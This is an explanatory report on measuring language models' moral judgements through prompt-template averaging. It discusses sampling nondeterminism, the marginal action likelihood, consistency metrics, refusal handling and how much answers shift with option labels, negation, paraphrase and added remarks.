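# Does averaging over prompt templates validly measure a language model's moral disposition?

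## What is prompt-template averaging?

Prompt-template averaging measures how a large language model answers moral questions. A researcher gives the model one moral dilemma in several fixed wordings and reports the mean of the answers. Each wording comes from a prompt template, which is reusable text that sets the answer format and has a slot for the dilemma. The mean usually estimates the probability that the model picks one of two actions, such as keeping a promise or breaking it.

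Researchers average over prompt templates because language models often change their answers when the wording changes, even if the meaning stays the same. Many then interpret the mean as a fact about what the model values, believes or prefers. This report calls that supposed fact a moral disposition, meaning a tendency to judge or act in a certain moral direction across a range of circumstances. Whether the mean can measure a moral disposition depends first on how researchers produce it.

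### Why one question gives many answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model then picks the next token at random, weighted by these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. Suppose a model gives the answer "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.4 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, those probabilities become about 0.69 and 0.31, and at temperature 0 the answer should always be "A". A run is one sampled answer to one prompt. Ten runs at temperature 1 might give six As and four Bs, or seven As and three Bs.

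A language model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, which should make every run identical. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. That order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When Thinking Machines fixed the order, all 1,000 texts were the same.

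These disturbances matter most when a model's probabilities are close to evenly split between answers. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured them in four models and found significant variation in token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less near 0 or 1. Hard moral dilemmas are likely to produce probabilities in that middle range. In models that write out their reasoning before answering, a small early rounding difference can also lead to a different chain of thought, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Some models don't let researchers set the temperature; *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) names GPT-5 as one. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of what a model tends to answer, so researchers sample many.

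Repeated runs account for variation in a model's answers to one fixed prompt, but the researcher still has to choose that prompt. The researcher can label the options A and B or ask for a yes or a no, can put either action first, and can word the demand for a short answer in many ways. These choices can decide the result even though they have no bearing on the ethics of the case. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a study of GPT models in which changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences. Since no wording is obviously the neutral one, researchers use several and average the results.

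Psychologists distinguish random error from systematic error. Random error varies by chance in either direction, so it tends to cancel out over many runs. Systematic error, such as a bias towards whichever option is labelled A, pushes scores the same way every time. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that an equivalent measurement would reproduce. Lin distinguishes the stability of scores when the same prompt is repeated, their agreement across equivalent wordings, and the coherence of answers to different questions about one trait. Template averaging is meant to address poor agreement across wordings.

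Validity is the separate matter of whether the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended property. Lin stresses that validity belongs to a particular interpretation of the scores, not to the instrument. Scores can be "reproducible yet invalid" because systematic error recurs when the measurement is repeated.

### From answers to a number

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave template averaging its formal statement. In their notation a survey question $x$ consists of a description and a set of possible actions, and $\theta$ stands for the model. A model returns text, whereas the researcher wants an action. So they group together all the texts $s$ that express a preference for action $a$ ("A", "(A)", "I would choose A" and so on) and write $c(a)$ for the group. The *action likelihood* is the total probability that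 the model gives to those texts:

$$p_\theta(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c(a)} p_\theta(s \mid x)$$

Nobody can list every such text, and many companies do not release token probabilities. Scherrer and colleagues therefore estimate the quantity by sampling $M$ answers, using fixed rules to match each one to an action, and calculating the share matched to $a$.

The next step brings in the wordings. Let $z$ be a question form, meaning a template together with an order of the two options, and let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of forms in use. The *marginal action likelihood* is a weighted sum of the action likelihoods under each form:

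$$p_\theta(a \mid \mathcal{Z}(x)) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} p_\theta(a \mid z(x))\, p(z)$$

The weight $p(z)$ sets how much each form counts. One might want it to match how often real users phrase a question that way, but that frequency is hard to establish, so Scherrer and colleagues leave the choice to the analyst and warn that different weights can lead to different conclusions. They weighted all forms equally, which makes the sum a plain mean.

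Two further measures describe what lies behind the mean, and both build on entropy, $H = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A choice between two actions has an entropy of 0 bits when the model always picks the same one and 1 bit when it splits evenly. *Average question-form-specific entropy* (QF-E) is the entropy under each form, averaged over the forms:

$$\text{QF-E} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Z}|}\sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} H\big[p_\theta(\cdot \mid z(x))\big]$$

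*Question-form consistency* (QF-C) compares the forms with one another. Write $\bar{p}$ for the mean distribution over actions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, expresses in bits how far one distribution departs from another, and

$$\text{QF-C} = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Z}|}\sum_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid z(x)) \,\|\, \bar{p}\big)$$

A value of 1 means that every form yields the same distribution. With two actions the lowest possible value is 0.

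When all question forms have equal weight, the entropy of the averaged answer equals QF-E plus (1 − QF-C). The average can therefore be uncertain because answers vary within a wording or because they differ between wordings, and the marginal action likelihood alone does not show how much each contributes.

Suppose two models answer the same dilemma in six forms. Model A splits its answers evenly between the two actions in every form. Model B always picks action 1 in three forms and action 2 in the other three. Both have a marginal action likelihood of 0.5. Model A's answers have an entropy of 1 bit in each form, so its QF-E is 1 bit, and their distribution in each form matches the mean, so its QF-C is 1. Model B's answers have an entropy of 0 in each form, so its QF-E is 0. In each form, model B gives probability 1 to an action whose mean probability is 0.5, a divergence of $\log_2(1/0.5)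 = 1$ bit, so its QF-C is 1 − 1 = 0.

A score of 0.5 accurately describes model A, which is evenly split between the two actions under every form. It doesn't describe model B under any form, because B always gives a definite answer that depends entirely on the wording. B's score also depends on which forms the researcher chose. With four forms that elicit action 1 and two that don't, B would have scored 0.67, while A would still have scored 0.5.

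Consistency and entropy depend on the temperature as well as the model. A model that chooses action 1 with 55% probability in three forms and 45% probability in the rest behaves almost exactly like model A at temperature 1, but exactly like model B at temperature 0.

### The 2023 survey and its successors

Scherrer and colleagues applied these measures to 1,367 dilemmas based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten rules of common morality, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive". In 687 of them, one action is plainly better, such as when a driver can either wait for a pedestrian or run the pedestrian over. OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted these cases, and human annotators voted on whether the preferred action was clear. The other 680 are ambiguous, such as one in which a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to die. The researchers wrote 100 ambiguous cases by hand, used an older OpenAI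 model to generate more like them, and filtered the results themselves.

The researchers put each dilemma to 28 models from seven companies, using three templates. They asked the model for a letter in "A/B", for a copy of the action it preferred in "Repeat", and for a yes or no in "Compare" on whether it preferred one action to the other. Each template presented the two actions in both orders, making six forms. At a temperature of 1, the researchers sampled five answers per form for the clear dilemmas and ten for the ambiguous ones, so each model gave 30 answers to a clear dilemma and 60 to an ambiguous one. They asked every question in a new context that contained no earlier answers.

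On the clear cases, most models put most of their probability on the common-sense action. The main exceptions were six very small models. On the ambiguous cases, most models were uncertain, but seven were not, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The averaged answers of these seven models had a mean entropy of about 0.7 bits, which corresponds to a split of roughly 80 to 20. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also agreed with one another. Across the ambiguous dilemmas, the marginal action likelihoods of every pair of these four models correlated at 0.75 or more.

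On the clear cases, three small OpenAI models among the 28 behaved much like Model B. They were certain under each question form but inconsistent between forms, and an inspection of their answers showed that both the order of the options and the template contributed. A plain average would have made them look unsure about whether to run over a pedestrian. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that models with low consistency and low entropy are hard to interpret, because they seem to hold definite beliefs that change with the phrasing.

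These results are out of date, and newer models show little of this hesitancy. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 302 dilemmas from the ambiguous set, using the same three templates, both orders and ten runs per form. For 19 of the 22 models, the median likelihood of the rule-breaking action was below 0.5, and most companies' newer models favored following the rules more strongly than their older ones.

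Other researchers average in looser ways. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) averages its value scores over five versions of each prompt, written by five different language models. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports its results under five templates side by side instead of averaging them, and the measured agreement with human groups depends somewhat on the template.

### Refusals and invalid answers

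Some models decline to answer moral questions, or return text that fits neither action. Before each question, Scherrer and colleagues told the models not to begin replies with "I cannot", but some still refused. The researchers excluded invalid answers from the count, and if a question form produced no valid answers, they entered 0.5 for it.

Excluding refusals changes what the score measures. Suppose that under one form a model refuses eight times out of ten and picks action 1 the other two times. The action likelihood for that form is two out of two, or 1, and it counts as much in the mean as a form that yielded ten answers. The average therefore describes only the answers the model gives and doesn't reflect even a strong tendency to decline.

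Entering 0.5 for empty forms instead pulls the average towards the middle. A model that always picks action 1 in three forms and always declines in the other three scores (3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5)/6 = 0.75. Without the empty forms it would score 1. Scherrer and colleagues counted a likelihood of 0.75 or more as a strong preference, so this model just qualifies. If it also declined every time in a fourth form, its score would fall to 0.67 and it would no longer qualify. A model that declines every time gets 0.5 in all six forms, so its QF-C is 1 and its QF-E is 1 bit. These are the same values as model A's, even though this model never chose an action.

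A separate count of refusals is needed to tell the two apart, and Scherrer and colleagues published one. Invalid answers stayed around 1 per cent for most of their models, but five models, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, refused comparatively often on the ambiguous dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer kept the 0.5 rule. In most of their models, refusals and invalid answers together made up less than 5 per cent of responses, but a small Llama 2 model had a far higher rate than the rest. The rule therefore has little effect on most scores but can badly distort a few. This is a particular danger when ranking models, because the scores of those that refuse most move towards 0.5 for reasons unrelated to the dilemma.

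### Two readings of the average

On a modest interpretation, the average summarises a model's answers to certain prompts. Over these six forms, at this temperature and with these weights, the model favoured action 1 with a probability of, say, 0.7. A researcher needs enough runs and an accurate record of refusals to defend that statement. A stronger interpretation is that the 0.7 measures a moral disposition, which would also appear in untested wordings and in situations that do not look like a survey.

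Published work moves between the two. Scherrer and colleagues define their quantity modestly, as the chance that a model picks an action when the question form is drawn at random, and they avoided questionnaires made for people because these presuppose a respondent with agency. Yet they also describe the result as the moral beliefs encoded in a model. Sauter and Schirmer go further, calling the marginal action likelihood "invariant" to equivalent question forms and taking the scores to represent the models' "default normative preferences". This invariance follows from the arithmetic, because a mean over a fixed list of forms is a single number however much the answers differ between forms. Model B therefore gets a score just as model A does. Sauter and Schirmer do check for indecision by counting the dilemmas on which a model's score is near 0.5, but those scores are already averaged over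 forms, so the count would not distinguish A from B.

The strong reading also covers two different comparisons. The 2023 correlations depend on how one model's scores vary across dilemmas, while the 2026 medians compare different models. If the templates raised all of a model's scores by the same amount, the correlations would not change, but the model's rank among other models could. Showing that the average orders dilemmas correctly within one model therefore does not show that it orders models correctly.

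## How much do moral answers change with the wording?

Researchers usually measure sensitivity to wording with a flip rate, the share of dilemmas on which a model's choice changes after they edit the prompt. Flip rates for moral questions range from about 6% to 97%. The spread comes partly from differences between models and partly from the edits, which can be as small as a new separator between two paragraphs or as large as a retelling of the whole story.

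A flip rate needs a baseline, because repeated runs of the same prompt can give different answers. If a model picks one of two actions with probability $p$, two runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% when $p$ is 0.9. The edit must also keep the moral question the same. If the new wording changes the meaning, a changed answer may be the right response, and averaging it with the old one mixes answers to two questions.

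### Option labels, order and answer format

Option labels have no moral content, so changing them tests whether wording alone affects a model's answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) generated 50,000 dilemmas modelled on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each prompt described two outcomes as "Case 1" and "Case 2" and asked for a one-word choice. They then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", swapped the labels or the descriptions, altered the punctuation and made a few other edits, which gave 16 versions in all. They ran the edits on models with downloadable weights and gave GPT models only one wording, although Lin's review describes the work as a study of GPT models.

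Replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53% of the choices of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and 20% of those of the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Random guessing would change half. Using the lettered labels and telling Llama 2 never to start its answer with "I" changed 97% of its choices, because its valid answers went from mostly "Case 1" to always "(B)".

Swapping the labels or the descriptions attaches each outcome to the other label, but only swapping the descriptions changes which outcome comes first. Mistral 7B changed 10% of its choices when the labels were swapped and 78% when the descriptions were swapped. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for one label. A preference for one position fits the figures better, because a model that followed a label would have often changed its choices in both tests.

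Habits like these can be mistaken for values. In the earlier test that Oh and Demberg replicated, the outcome that spared men appeared under "Case 1" about three times as often as the outcome that spared women. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to favor sparing men. Once Oh and Demberg balanced the options, some models showed no clear preference on several of the traits.

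Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent of the four models compared, yet it made the same choice in all 16 versions for only 13% of the dilemmas. That figure overstates the effect of wording, because Oh and Demberg compared single answers sampled at a temperature of 0.6. A model that picked one outcome 95% of the time under every version would make the same choice in all 16 for only about 44% of dilemmas. Changing the separator flipped 11% of Llama's choices, which may be little more than sampling. Swapping the labels flipped 37%, which is too many for sampling alone to explain if sampling flips at most 11%.

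One of the edits changed the question itself, from which case was better "for autonomous driving" to which was better "for you". Llama 3.1 70B changed 14% of its choices in response, hardly more than when only a separator changed.

The layout of the task can matter as much as the labels. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B on posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The models had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 23% of verdicts. Moving the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, also changed 23%. This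 second change affected 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary set of posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose equal numbers of posts for each of the four blame verdicts, based on GPT-4.1's answers. In their full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts flip least.

When the models received the post with no instructions, 55% of verdicts changed. Because that prompt did not ask for one of five verdicts, the models mostly gave advice, and a second model had to infer a verdict from it. Two people who inferred verdicts from a sample of the replies agreed with each other only 66% of the time. The change in the answers is real (the share blaming the narrator fell from 38% to 9%), but it comes from a change in the task as well as the wording.

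Order can also affect newer models. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro in 48,000 simulated conversations about 200 dilemmas. In each conversation, a user gave one reason for an action and one against. Reversing their order changed whether the model recommended the action or advised against it in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. The models tended to give more weight to the reason that came second.

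On average, the order of the reasons had a significant effect only when they arrived in separate messages. In that arrangement, a user who replies to advice with a reason against it may seem to be objecting, and Tennant and colleagues note that later considerations could signal the user's own leaning. When both reasons were in one message, as both options are in a survey template, the average effect was not significant. Answers to individual dilemmas could still flip in either direction and cancel out in that average.

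### Yes, no and negation

A yes-or-no template has to name one of the actions, and which one it names can affect the answer. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested this on both models and people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. One of their scenarios, as 404 Media reported it, concerns someone who hates a job that helps many people. The question can be worded as whether to quit or as whether to stay. Both wordings present the same moral choice between the only two options, so a consistent respondent who answers yes to one answers no to the other.

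*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the four experiments. In the first, 285 people in the United States and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. On the moral dilemmas, the models leaned towards "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o was an exception. People's answers shifted somewhat with the wording but did not lean towards "no".

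The models also preferred doing nothing over acting more strongly than people did, a tendency called omission bias. The design separates this preference from the lean towards "no" because "yes" sometimes endorses acting and sometimes holding back. Both biases appeared again in a second experiment, with 474 new participants and rewritten dilemmas, and in a third based on everyday conflicts from Reddit.

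In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases, but the untuned version and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. Training for chat may therefore have caused the sensitivity to wording, or at least made it worse.

Negation is a harder case. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 23 models 14 dilemmas, each in four wordings, and sampled 30 answers per wording. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that may save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just worked at a business that would be easy to rob. The model agrees or disagrees with a proposal, and Elkins and Chun convert its answer into a vote for or against the robbery. The table gives the proposals for this dilemma and the average rate of votes for the action across all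 14 dilemmas.

| Proposal | Vote for the action | Chinese commercial models | US commercial models | Small open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They should rob the store | Agree | 31% | 25% | 29% |
| They should not rob the store | Disagree | 27% | 40% | 80% |
| They should save their daughter even if they must rob the store | Agree | 34% | 34% | 46% |
| They should not save their daughter if they must rob the store | Disagree | 49% | 61% | 97% |

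For each model and dilemma, Elkins and Chun subtracted the lowest of the four rates from the highest. The gap averaged 0.52 overall, 0.36 for each commercial group and 0.81 for the small open models. They describe this gap as the effect of wording on logically equivalent questions.

The four proposals are not logically equivalent. Someone who thinks the repairman may rob the store but has no duty to do it would disagree with both "should rob" and "should not rob", and would get the largest possible gap, 1, without any contradiction. The last proposal, that the parents should not save their daughter, is even less closely tied to robbery. Many people would reject it, including people who hope for another way to pay, yet the scoring counts every rejection as a vote for robbery. This proposal produced the highest rate in all three groups. Elkins and Chun acknowledge that "should not" may cue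 different reasoning, because it implies that somebody had considered the action.

Sampling noise also inflates the gap, because the gap is the highest of four estimates minus the lowest. With 30 answers per wording, a model that split its answers evenly under every wording would have an expected gap of about 0.19, just under the 0.2 threshold below which Elkins and Chun call a result robust.

The first two proposals make a fairer comparison. Going from "should" to "should not", the average rate fell by 4 points in the Chinese commercial models and rose by 15 in the US ones. Some of that rise could come from models that treat the action as permissible but not required. The 51-point rise in the small open models probably has a simpler cause, such as ignoring the word "not" or a general habit of disagreeing. They disagreed with "should" 71% of the time and with "should not" 80% of the time,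 and either cause would produce similar rates for the two wordings.

### Paraphrase and narrative viewpoint

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also edited the stories of the dilemmas, which the edits described so far left unchanged. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to rewrite 2,939 Reddit posts in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked whether 100 of the edited posts kept the core conflict, avoided unintended changes and read naturally. Both judged that all 100 kept the core conflict, and 94% passed every check.

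Three of the edits were superficial: removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail such as the weather, or adding an irrelevant sentence. They flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is probably slightly more than noise alone would have flipped. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard the flips as noise because three runs on the original posts were not unanimous 8.3% of the time. But the 7.5% compares one new run with the majority of those three, and noise affects that measure less. If a model gives its less likely verdict 10% of the time, three runs will fail to be unanimous 27% of the time, but one new run will differ from the majority only 12% of the time. Measured the same way as the 7.5%, noise would flip about 3–6% of verdicts. The effect of the edits is clearest in GPT-4.1, which was not unanimous on 3.9% of posts and flipped on 7.3% of the edited ones.

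Changing the viewpoint flipped 24% of verdicts, far more than noise can explain. GPT-4.1's verdicts flipped least often (17%) and Qwen2.5's most often (30%). The models were also less likely to blame one party and more likely to blame everyone or no one.

Both rewritten versions drop the forum's language, and this may matter more than the change in viewpoint. The original posts were in the first person, and a version that stayed in the first person still flipped 21% of verdicts, compared with 27% for the third-person version. The first-person version ends with "Am I at fault?" instead of asking whether the narrator is "the asshole". A person can be partly at fault without being an asshole, so a careful judge might answer the two questions differently. The forum's name also brings its own conventions, including a tendency to side with the narrator. Reviewers checked that the conflict was the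 same, but this does not establish that the versions asked the same question about it.

### Added remarks

An added remark should not change the answer if it is irrelevant to the case, but a relevant one may. Six of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's edits added or changed a remark that might sway the verdict, and together they flipped 11% of verdicts. Some of these remarks are evidence. For example, a judge may reasonably assign more blame to a narrator who admits to having reacted the same way before. Reporting that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 points, the largest shift of the six.

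Lines in which narrators defended themselves raised the share of verdicts against them by 1.9 points across all posts. In one post, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. When the post ended with its original question about whether he was wrong, three of the four models blamed no one. When it ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead, three of the four blamed him. The facts of the quarrel were the same, but the new ending could suggest that he was less willing to reconsider.

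In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tried to exclude evidence of this kind. They collected 30 short narratives and 30 images that were pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a bad smell). They left out anything extreme enough to excuse someone from a duty, and separated each narrative from the dilemma with the word "Later". They tested the narratives on GPT-4.1 and three small models, using the dilemmas from Scherrer and colleagues' survey.

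On the ambiguous dilemmas, the narratives changed the probability of an action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, counting both increases and decreases as positive changes. Shaw and colleagues read these probabilities directly from the models' outputs and averaged over both orders of the options, so neither sampling nor option order explains the result. Images had a similar but weaker effect.

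On the clear dilemmas, unpleasant narratives lowered the probability of the moral action in Llama 3.2 3B by 30 points compared with no narrative. Most of that drop had little to do with mood. Unpleasant narratives lowered the probability by at most 9 points compared with neutral ones in any model, so a neutral narrative alone must have lowered Llama's by about 20 points. Mood mattered more when models judged other people's conduct. In a set of 500 everyday situations, unpleasant narratives made Gemma 3 4B 48 points more likely to call an action wrong than no narrative did, and 53 points more likely than neutral narratives did. On 250 longer Reddit posts, narratives still changed the verdicts, but the direction varied between models.

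Tennant and colleagues found more stability. Neither remarks about the weather nor messages in capital letters changed the average judgement of any of their four models. Relevant new facts still changed the models' judgements, by up to 0.66 on a scale from −1 to 1. These results don't contradict Shaw's, because Tennant and colleagues report an average in which shifts up and down cancel, whereas Shaw and colleagues averaged the size of the shifts. Tennant and colleagues also tested much larger models, and remarks about the weather are a milder distraction than a vivid unpleasant scene.

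The user's opinion had a small effect. When the user began by saying what they thought they should do, the answers of the two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro moved towards that view by 2–6.5% of the scale on average, while those of Claude Opus 4.6 did not move significantly. In a dilemma about the user's own life, the user's view may be relevant to good advice, so some of this movement could be appropriate.

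### Clear cases and newer models

Answers vary less with wording when one option is plainly better, but only if the model can handle the format. Oh and Demberg also gave their models cases in which the car could either kill people or spare them. Llama 3.1 70B spared them 99% of the time with "Case" labels and 94% with lettered ones. Its worst result, 79%, came from a layout that listed option (B) before option (A). Llama 2 7B fell from 90% with "Case" labels to 51%, about chance, with lettered ones.

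The other studies had mostly similar results. Elkins and Chun found that answers barely differed between wordings of a dilemma about patient confidentiality, but differed greatly between wordings of dilemmas about theft for medical care and collateral damage in war. Shaw and colleagues found that narratives changed answers to clear dilemmas less than answers to ambiguous ones in every model they tested except Llama 3.2 3B.

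A model's consistency when a prompt is repeated also helps predict which answers will change with the wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled 15 answers to each of 200 original posts and found that the posts with the most divided answers were the most likely to get a different answer after an edit. The correlations ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. These are far from perfect, so repeating one prompt will not identify every dilemma where the wording matters.

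Newer and larger models generally answer more consistently than older or smaller ones, but the progress is uneven. On Elkins and Chun's measure, Gemini 3 Flash had a gap of 0.00 and GPT-5.1 had 0.20, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.71. The gap fell from 0.43 to 0.13 between the Chinese models GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, but rose from 0.20 to 0.41 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Because the four wordings differ in meaning, a large gap is weaker evidence of confusion than a small gap is of consistency.

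Written reasoning helps some models. xAI's Grok 4.1 had a gap of 0.48 without it and 0.23 with it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four older reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and still found that 19% of verdicts changed with the layout of the task. The two tests used different edits, so we can't tell from them whether reasoning helps more with negation than with layout.

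### How people compare

People's moral judgements also depend on presentation. Elkins and Chun cite Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's classic finding that people reverse their preferences when equivalent outcomes are described as losses instead of gains. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. Critics dispute the validity of such experiments, which also concern behaviour in a physical setting, not answers to a reworded question.

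Some well-known "framing effects" in human moral judgement involve more than wording. *A moral Turing test*, a study of how people react to moral judgements written by models, describes one such effect, in which people are less willing to sacrifice someone to save others if they must push the person onto the tracks themselves. Pushing someone is a different act from the one in the standard trolley case, so people can answer the two cases differently without being inconsistent.

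Cheung and colleagues offer the most direct comparison of people and models, because both answered the same reworded questions. Rewording affected people's answers too, but much less than the models'. That result covers yes-or-no questions and four models from 2024. It doesn't show how often people would change their answers if someone moved the instructions, retold the story in the third person or replaced "Case 1" with "(A)".

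## Which errors does averaging remove, and which does it leave?

Averaging removes errors that differ from template to template and leaves errors that all the templates share. Adding more templates of the same kind therefore makes a score more precise, but not necessarily closer to the model's moral disposition. To cancel a shared error, a researcher has to know what causes it and include templates in which the same cause shifts the score in the opposite direction.

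### A model of one answer

Suppose a researcher puts one dilemma to a model in $T$ templates, with $R$ runs of each, and scores an answer 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. A simple model of the answer in run $r$ of template $t$ is

$$y_{tr} = \theta + c + u_t + \varepsilon_{tr}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's stance on the dilemma, the average answer it would give if the form of the question had no effect. (In the formula for the marginal action likelihood, the same letter stood for the model itself.) A template's effect consists of $c$, which is the same for all the templates, and $u_t$, which varies between them and has a mean of zero. The last term is sampling noise, which varies from run to run.

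The mean of all the answers estimates $\theta + c$. If the template effects and the noise are independent, with variances $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the variance of that mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{TR}$$

Suppose the varying template effects have a standard deviation of 0.2, and ignore sampling noise. If $c$ is zero, the typical error is 0.2 with one template, 0.1 with four, 0.05 with 16 and 0.02 with 100. The variance shrinks as $1/T$, so the typical error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. If $c$ is 0.15, the typical error is $\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.2^2/T}$, which is 0.25 with one template, 0.18 with four, 0.16 with 16 and 0.15 with 100. Adding more templates can't bring it below 0.15.

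Extra runs reduce only sampling noise, which may be the smaller source of error. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) collected repeated moral ratings under equivalent forms of the same question. In the median model configuration, about 10% of the variation between forms came from sampling noise and the other 90% came from the forms themselves.

We cannot determine $c$ from the answers alone. Every template estimates $\theta + c$, so a hundred templates can agree closely and all be wrong by the same amount. Many other errors affect only some templates. If ten templates consist of two groups of five close paraphrases, averaging them may reduce these errors more like averaging two templates than ten.

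### Balanced versions and random paraphrases

Suppose a model tends to say "yes", which adds 0.2 to the score when "yes" means action 1 and subtracts 0.2 when it means action 2. Fifty paraphrases of "Should she do action 1?" all have the same error of +0.2, so averaging them doesn't remove it. If half the questions ask about action 2 instead, the +0.2 and −0.2 errors cancel exactly. A question about action 1 and the matching question about action 2 form a flip pair, because they pose the same choice and reverse one feature of the answer format.

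*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) uses the term response orthogonality for tests that set the trait and the bias against each other in this way.

Choosing at random which action each question names also helps, but less reliably than a deliberate even split, which removes this error entirely. Six random choices split three and three only 31% of the time, and the typical error left in the average is $0.2/\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.08. The six forms in Scherrer and colleagues' survey are balanced because they make up three flip pairs, in which swapping the two actions changes which one goes with "A", is listed first or goes with "yes".

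When several features of a prompt can bias the answer, a researcher can cross them by using every combination. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) did this with questions about similarity, such as which of two sets of countries is closer to a third. Their 32 prompts combined five features with two settings each: the type of label (letters or symbols), the order of the labels, the order of the sets, whether the question asked for the closer or the farther set, and whether it asked for an explanation.

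GPT-4 chose the first option 63% of the time overall, and in its most biased setup it chose the set labelled B 92% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 was most biased in a setup that used symbols instead of letters, where it chose the first option 99% of the time. The least biased prompts also differed between the two models, so Brucks and Toubia advise against looking for a single neutral prompt.

Two simpler remedies failed. Telling GPT-4 that the order and labels were random barely changed its answers. Replacing letters with symbols reduced its bias toward one label but increased its bias toward the first option from 54% to 73%.

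Taking the majority answer over all 32 prompts removed the label and position bias. The researchers had filled the sets at random, so an unbiased respondent should choose "Set 2" about half the time, regardless of its label and position. The majority answer was "Set 2" 50.01% of the time for GPT-4 and 50.06% for Llama 3.1.

Brucks and Toubia point out that a coin flip would also pass this test. They therefore ran another experiment with single words, judging accuracy by a rough computer measure of word similarity, and found that aggregated answers were more accurate as well as less biased. Their models are old and the task is not a moral one. The argument for balance still applies to moral dilemmas because it is arithmetic, but accuracy can't be checked this way when a dilemma is contested and has no agreed answer.

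### What an inverted scale leaves in

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) applies balancing to moral ratings. It had 15 models, now two or three years old, rate their agreement from 1 to 7 with nine statements from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire written for people. Five statements endorse impartial beneficence, which means caring for everyone equally, even at great personal cost. The other four endorse instrumental harm, such as torturing an innocent person to prevent a bombing.

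The researchers wrote six versions of the instructions and sampled ten answers to each of the nine statements under each version, for a total of 540 answers per model. Two versions describe the scale only in words, one starting from "Strongly Disagree" and the other from "Strongly Agree". The other four add numbers and cover every combination of which end of the scale comes first and whether 7 means strong agreement or strong disagreement. Marraffini and colleagues argue that a bias on a one-dimensional scale can only raise or lower the answer, so inverting the scale and averaging should reduce the bias.

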